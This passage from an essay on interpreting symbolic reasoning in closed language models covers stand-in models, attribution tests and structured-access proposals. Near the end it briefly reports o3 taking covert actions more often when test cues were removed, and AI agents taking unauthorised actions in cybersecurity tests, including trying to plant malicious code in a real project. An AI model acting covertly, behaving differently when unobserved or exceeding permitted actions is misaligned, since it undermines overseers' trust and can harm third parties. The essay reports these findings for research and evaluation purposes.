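| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears when the correct answer is held fixed, and it reverses when both models are also right. Keeping only correct answers restricts the range of log-odds, which can itself lower a correlation, so the last two rows need some caution. In the earlier version, Chlenski and colleagues wrote that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement about reasons. In the revision, they wrote that fidelity partly reflects agreement on the answers, a weaker but better-supported claim.

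Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Pairs of models that scored high on it nearly always scored high on attribution fidelity too, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the models will respond alike to other changes. On ANLI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but when the researchers reworded the instructions, the resulting shifts in the two models' log-odds had a squared correlation below 0.1.

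### Similar attention, different causes

The five open models distributed their attention in much the same way. On BoolQ, the median squared correlation between models for the average attention each sentence received was 0.904. Yet one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. Part of the reason is that attention is never negative, while a sentence can push the answer in either direction. When the researchers ignored the direction, attention explained 20% of the variation across all sentences and about 14% across sentences from the passage.

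Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion", because a measurement that requires full access to a model revealed less about causes than deleting sentences through an interface did. The result is a good reason not to treat similar attention patterns as proof that two models reason alike. But it has little bearing on the heads that Yang and colleagues identified in Llama, because the Meta study combined attention across all heads and layers, which could easily hide a few important heads.

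Another internal measurement did better. For sentences from the passage, how far a deletion moved one model's final state explained 42.5% of the variation in the deletion's effect on another model. Some internal measurements can therefore carry over between models to some extent, but each one has to be tested.

### Prompts where a stand-in works well

Prompts varied widely around the average of 0.404. Chlenski and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-14B could identify the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, the same sentence mattered most to both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time in that top third, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63%.

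Researchers can calculate this ranking without access to GPT-4o, so it is a practical way to decide when to rely on a stand-in. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not work as a substitute for the ranking. But the ranking favors prompts that Qwen answered "true", which made up more than four-fifths of the top third, probably because a single sentence can state that something is so, while a "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out. The match in the top third also fell to between 40% and 49% when a closed model made a mistake that Qwen didn't, so a stand-in is least useful for explaining errors peculiar to the closed model.

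### What sentence deletion can't show

Comparing attributions doesn't test symbolic reasoning, because two models can depend on the same text but use it differently. Given "Ann has the pie, Tim has the jam", both might depend on the second clause to answer who has the jam, but one could follow a pointer to Tim while the other picks the nearest name before "jam". Two models with the same mechanism could also have different attributions if one gave more weight to an irrelevant clause. Chlenski and colleagues say that leave-one-out ablation may not suit claims about circuits, and suggest extending the work to activation patching.

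The closed models in the study are also old by late 2026, and newer ones often reason in hidden text before they answer. Even the old ones changed over time. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeated runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with the attributions collected about two months earlier.

### Structures that recur in open models

The argument for transfer is that similar mechanisms appear in many models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval in nine models from three families, and McCoy and colleagues fitted their symbolic formula to seven models. If a mechanism appears in models built by different companies, its cause is probably something the models have in common, such as being trained to predict varied text. Closed models are trained this way too. Li and Webb found that varied data mattered more than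 a network's design, which strengthens the argument because outsiders rarely know a closed model's design.

But these open models are not a random sample. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody has defined what a representative sample of language models would be. It is also unclear what counts as the same mechanism in two models. Trott suggests comparing what the parts do, where they are, when they appear in training, how they connect to other parts, and what geometric form they take. In a test on 36 small Pythia models (four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points), attention heads that attend to the previous token emerged at about the same stage of training, but their positions varied much more. A prediction that a closed model has symbolic induction heads should therefore specify what the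 heads do, not which layer they are in.

Evidence from more complicated tasks is mixed. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama were 52% to 82% alike in structure, and warns against calling them universal. *Mechanist* (2026) tested whether models could judge a fact correctly when someone in the text believed otherwise. The mechanism usually involved several attention heads and was more spread out in larger open models. This makes it harder to extrapolate to commercial models, which may be larger still.

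Even a single model may not use the same mechanism for different versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 17 versions of a task that requires linking things to their properties. The circuit found for each version also explained the model's behaviour on the other in only 43 of the 136 pairs. Finding a circuit with one style of prompt is therefore limited evidence that the same model uses it for another style, and weaker evidence that a different model does.

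### A signature that an interface could reveal

Researchers could make a better case for transfer by taking a mechanism found in several open models, working out an unusual output pattern it should produce, and looking for that pattern in a closed model. Accuracy is a poor choice of pattern because many mechanisms produce right answers. A better choice is the specific pattern of wrong answers that the blurred positional mechanism predicts.

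Suppose a prompt lists what 20 people love, with tea in the tenth clause, jam in the eleventh and pie in the seventeenth, and asks what the person in the tenth clause loves. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms raise the score of only the right answer, tea, while the positional mechanism also raises the scores of nearby items. The log-odds of jam against pie should therefore isolate the positional mechanism without any patching.

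A model might simply prefer the word "jam", so the tester should run the prompt again with jam and pie exchanged:

neighbour advantage = ½ [ℓ(jam nearby) − ℓ(pie nearby)],

where ℓ = log p(jam) − log p(pie). If ℓ is 3.2 in the first version and −2.0 in the second, the neighbour advantage is 2.6, and the general preference for "jam", which is 0.6, cancels out. Repeating this at other distances and other places in the list would trace the shape of the blur. If the closed model works like the open ones, three things should happen:

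- **The blur should be wider in the middle of the list.** Near the beginning and end, the advantage should be limited to the closest clauses.
- **Clauses should matter more than words.** Adding a few filler sentences between clauses should leave the pattern much the same. If the model is just confusing words that are close together, the advantage should shrink.
- **Content should not matter.** The pattern should be similar for ordinary names, rare names and invented words.

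The test has to work on open models first, and it might not. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reproduced the finding that the positional mechanism is weak in the middle of a list in one small Gemma model, but like the original study it used patching, which makes the mechanisms point to different items. On an ordinary prompt they all point to the same item, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw signs that the positional signal weakens when the lexical one is close to it. The log-odds might still show an advantage too small to change the answer, but if they show none in Gemma, Qwen and Llama, the signature is useless and the test should go no further. If they show one, researchers could fit the expected pattern on two of the families and check that it predicts the third before they try a closed model.

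Interfaces may also omit jam or pie from the short list of tokens they return when the model gives tea a very high probability. Discarding those prompts would leave a sample in which the model's predictions are unusually uncertain. The Meta study had a similar problem with GPT-4.1, where typically only about 75% of the sentence deletions could be compared with another model's.

One way around this is to ask "Does Tim love jam?" and compare the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) used this kind of question to extend a measurement from open models to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two of its three wordings gave complete results for both. But judging a proposed answer is a different task from producing one, so the tester would have to confirm in open models that both versions show the same blur. The test could then be run on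 a few closed models, such as GPT-4.1, which provided log-probabilities in December 2025 according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

The tester should decide in advance what counts as failure. One reasonable rule is that the prediction fails if the closed model's neighbour advantage in the middle of the list is clearly smaller than the smallest found in any open model. It also fails if the advantage depends on the number of words between items instead of the number of clauses, or disappears with invented words. Any of these results would be evidence that the closed model doesn't retrieve items the way the open models do.

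A closed model could fail this test and still have symbols. A model with exact pointers would never confuse the tenth clause with the eleventh, so its neighbour advantage would be zero. If it also answered correctly on much longer lists, it might be closer to a symbol system than any of the open models. A pass would make it more likely that the closed model uses the same mechanism as the open ones, but a different mechanism could produce the same confusion between neighbouring clauses, and only access to the activations could rule that out.

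## Letting outsiders inspect a closed model without releasing it

A company can let outsiders experiment on a model's activations while the weights stay on its own computers. Proposals for doing this are called structured access. They range from an interface that returns a few more numbers to a guarded room on the company's premises, and each would allow different experiments on symbols.

### The case for more than a text interface

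For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers about the access they needed. One described the problem of studying variable binding. GPT-4 could keep track of what x and y stood for, but outsiders couldn't see inside it. The open models of the time did the task so badly that the researcher wondered whether their mechanisms were worth understanding. Open models can now handle simple binding, but harder cases raise the same problem. For example, the two models that could follow Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences about food and drinks were both closed.

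Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build an interface for research. It would return logits, keep old versions available, allow some further training, and include families of models that differ only in size or tuning. With logits, a tester could see how close a model came to answering 62 instead of 63 in base 9. With a family of models, a tester could check whether models depart from a rule less often as they get larger, as limitivism predicts. They also mentioned letting researchers ask whether a string of text is in the training data. Even a limited number of these queries would help someone look for pairings that appear there in only one order.

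They left out access to weights and activations, because these are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. One interviewee said that none of the methods was practical for the largest models. Weights and activations are still sensitive, but the second reason is now much weaker, since Yang and colleagues have patched attention heads in a model with 70 billion parameters and Anthropic's staff have traced addition in a commercial one.

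Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for giving outsiders more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They were concerned with safety audits, in which a finite number of prompts can reveal a fault but can't establish that a model has none. They proposed "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any process on a model, including edits to its internal states, but not copy its weights. This would be enough for nearly all the tests that look for symbols inside a model.

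*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of prompting. It argues that every audit needs at least query access, and that querying suits AI well because auditors can easily repeat queries and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This argument is good for checking whether a bank's chatbot treats customers fairly, but much weaker for testing whether a model reasons symbolically, because two networks can give identical answers by different mechanisms.

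### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the American service that gives researchers access to open models, already works roughly as Casper and colleagues had in mind. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A researcher writes an experiment with a program called NNsight, which converts it into a list of operations and sends the list to the computers that hold the model. Those computers insert the operations into the model's computation and return only the values the researcher marked for saving.

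Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one attention head carries the variable in Yang and colleagues' task. The target prompt follows the pattern ABA and the source prompt follows ABB, but both have the answer "ks". If the head carries the variable, patching it should move the model towards "ixe". The request would tell the host to do the following:

1. Run the source prompt and keep the head's output at the last "^".
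2. Run the target prompt normally and keep the logits of "ks" and "ixe".
3. Run the target prompt again, replace the head's output at the last "^" with the one from step 1, and let the later layers continue.
4. Calculate how far the patch moved the model from "ks" towards "ixe", and save that score.

The researcher receives one number, such as the 1.2 in the earlier example. The head's output and the logits never leave the host. But the host of a closed model would still reveal a few other things:

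- **The model's layout.** To name a head, the researcher has to know how many layers and heads there are. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees raised this objection to any such arrangement.
- **The tokenizer's divisions.** The researcher has to know which token is the last "^".
- **A fact about the mechanism.** A high score means that this head matters for this task.

The host could hide part of the model's layout by giving each attention head a random code. But then outsiders could not check whether the three groups of heads come in the expected order, from early layers to late ones.

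Returning scores reveals far less than returning activations. A search through all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1 70B, with 200 pairs of prompts, takes about a million patched runs but needs to return only 5,120 averages. GPT-OSS-20b produces 2,880 activation values per token at each of the 25 layers that McCoy and colleagues edited, or 7.2 billion values for 10,000 prompts of ten tokens each. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximate the model's weights.

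DISCOVER needs many activations to fit its formula, but the fitting doesn't have to happen on the researcher's computer. NNsight requests can include training loops, so a host could fit the formula, insert its output into the model and return only the accuracy. The host could train a map between an algorithm and a network in the same way. It could also repeat the test on a copy of the model with random weights, which is one of the main safeguards against finding symbols that aren't there.

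NDIF hosts only models with open weights. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-OSS-20b among them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe that companies could adopt the system for closed models while keeping their weights secret. Anthropic has had a comparable internal tool, Garçon, since at least 2021, so the basic technology is not the obstacle. But Garçon lets users run any code, which makes it unsafe for several people to share one copy of a model. NDIF restricts requests to a fixed set of operations so that many researchers can share a copy.

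### Guarded rooms and sealed computers

A company could also invite researchers to its premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. A visitor with full access could do everything an employee can, including training a transcoder and drawing attribution graphs. But visits are expensive and hard to repeat, and the DISCOVER experiment took thousands of hours of computing time. Researchers could shorten their visits by first developing their code on a mock version of the model, which Casper and colleagues discuss for remote audits. For many experiments on symbols, an open-weight model could serve as the mock version.

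Secure enclaves are another option. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. This protects both the developer and the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators also have secrets, which most access arrangements neglect. For example, an evaluator with a new set of shuffled-alphabet puzzles doesn't want the developer to see and train on them.

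In 2026, Google DeepMind let two outside organisations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model, using PySyft, software made by the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies. The pilot kept the test items secret, but OpenMined describes only prompts and responses, so it was still a behavioural test. An earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used GPT-2, whose weights are public.

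A design by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, would give evaluators more access. Tinfoil (2026), which supplies the enclaves, says they could record activations and steer the model's internal representations while the weights stayed inside. That is much of what an experiment on binding requires. The design is still a proposal, and Tinfoil, which is Pour Demain's partner and has a stake in the design, doesn't report testing it on a leading closed model.

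The proposals would permit these experiments:

| Access | Experiments on symbols | Still impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities and fixed versions | Measuring near misses, repeating old tests | Any internal test |
| Reading activations | Training classifiers to detect roles or variables | Checking whether the model uses what they detect |
| Editing activations remotely | Patching heads, exchanging binding IDs, DISCOVER | Watching a mechanism form |
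| Full access on the premises | All of the above, plus attribution graphs | Watching a mechanism form, unless the company shares checkpoints |
| Checkpoints and searchable training data | Watching a mechanism form (with editing), finding unseen pairings | Comparing different training data |

### What outsiders get in 2026

Most outside evaluators still get much less than this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can often only send prompts and read the output, which sometimes includes the model's reasoning. Apollo Research and the UK institute, AISI, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Government testers get some things that the public doesn't. AISI has thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for "in-depth model access", but the examples it gives are non-public tools and details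 of safeguards, neither of which would help anyone find a variable inside the model.

In one exception that comes close to an internal test, Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to edit the written reasoning of o3, a reasoning model, in the middle of a task. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that o3 took covert actions 13.2% of the time, and 24.2% after the researchers removed passages suggesting that the task might be a test. With the same access, a researcher could change a carried 1 to a 0 in a model's arithmetic and see whether the answer changed to match, which would show whether the model uses the written digit. Apollo now wants outside evaluators to have access to activations as well, and to any tools for steering a model that the developer's own evaluators use.

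Companies' programmes for academic researchers mostly don't address the problem of inspecting closed models. The OpenAI programme that Bucknall and Trager describe subsidises prompts, which makes large behavioural tests affordable but doesn't let researchers inspect the model itself.

Some companies that keep their best models closed also release smaller ones with open weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and Google's Gemma models. These models have made many of the experiments in this field possible. They are probably the most useful thing these companies have done for research on symbolic reasoning, since outsiders can run any internal test on them without asking permission. But a smaller model is still a stand-in for the closed one, and it may not use the same mechanisms even though the same company made both.

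The European Union has gone furthest towards making access an obligation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers models that pose "systemic risk", such as by helping to build weapons or escaping human control. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define "appropriate", and they propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts. At the middle level they can read some activations, and at the highest they can also change them.

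The code is more specific about access for a company's own evaluators. According to Apollo Research, it lists activations, gradients and logits as part of adequate access, where appropriate. Apollo wants outsiders to have the same access unless the company can show that they don't need it. Even if the EU agreed, the rule would cover only evaluations of serious risks. It would not give access to a psychologist who wanted to know whether Claude has variables, although a safety evaluator might develop tools that the psychologist could use later.

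### Leaks, costs and the choice of questions

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list risks they identified with 39 experts and support from Google. The list includes theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, stolen passwords and access that someone forgets to revoke. Outsiders might also learn things useful to competitors without copying any weights. Bucknall and Trager note that even a model's size can be sensitive, because rivals may take it as a target.

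The usual safeguards are confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of every request. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another. Most experiments on symbols allow a better safeguard because they can return very little data. Sharing 5,120 averages is much less risky for a company than sharing billions of activations. The company would still have to watch for researchers who combined many harmless-looking requests to reconstruct something larger, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure at once.

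Outside tests can also go wrong. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests at the UK institute, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity tests. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards. Neither step is necessary for a symbolic reasoning test such as asking a model to continue "ks ^ ixe ^".

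Expense is a more serious obstacle for these experiments. DISCOVER was already costly to run on GPT-OSS-20b, and the leading closed models are probably much larger. A company would also need staff to review requests and keep the system secure. Sharing one copy of the model among many users reduces the cost, and simple patching needs fairly little computing. But free access to weights hasn't been enough to draw researchers to large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on language model internals and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, although much better open models were available. They suspect that engineering difficulties partly explain this. A company that let researchers inspect its model but made them pay for the computing might get few requests.

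The hardest objection to answer is that the company would decide who gets access. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly gave the UK institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the reasons were unconfirmed, and Anthropic has since said it is working to expand access. If a government institute can lose access like this, a university laboratory whose research might embarrass the company has little protection. The company could also approve only experiments that were likely to favor its model, or use a confidentiality agreement to stop researchers from publishing unfavorable results.

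Bucknall and Trager suggest leaving these decisions to a board that is independent of the company's own research, or to an outside organisation. Such a board could approve an experiment and its publication together, before anyone knew the result. Researchers would still have to trust that the company had run their request on the real model. An enclave could help by proving which program had run and on which weights, if someone had first confirmed that the product used those weights.
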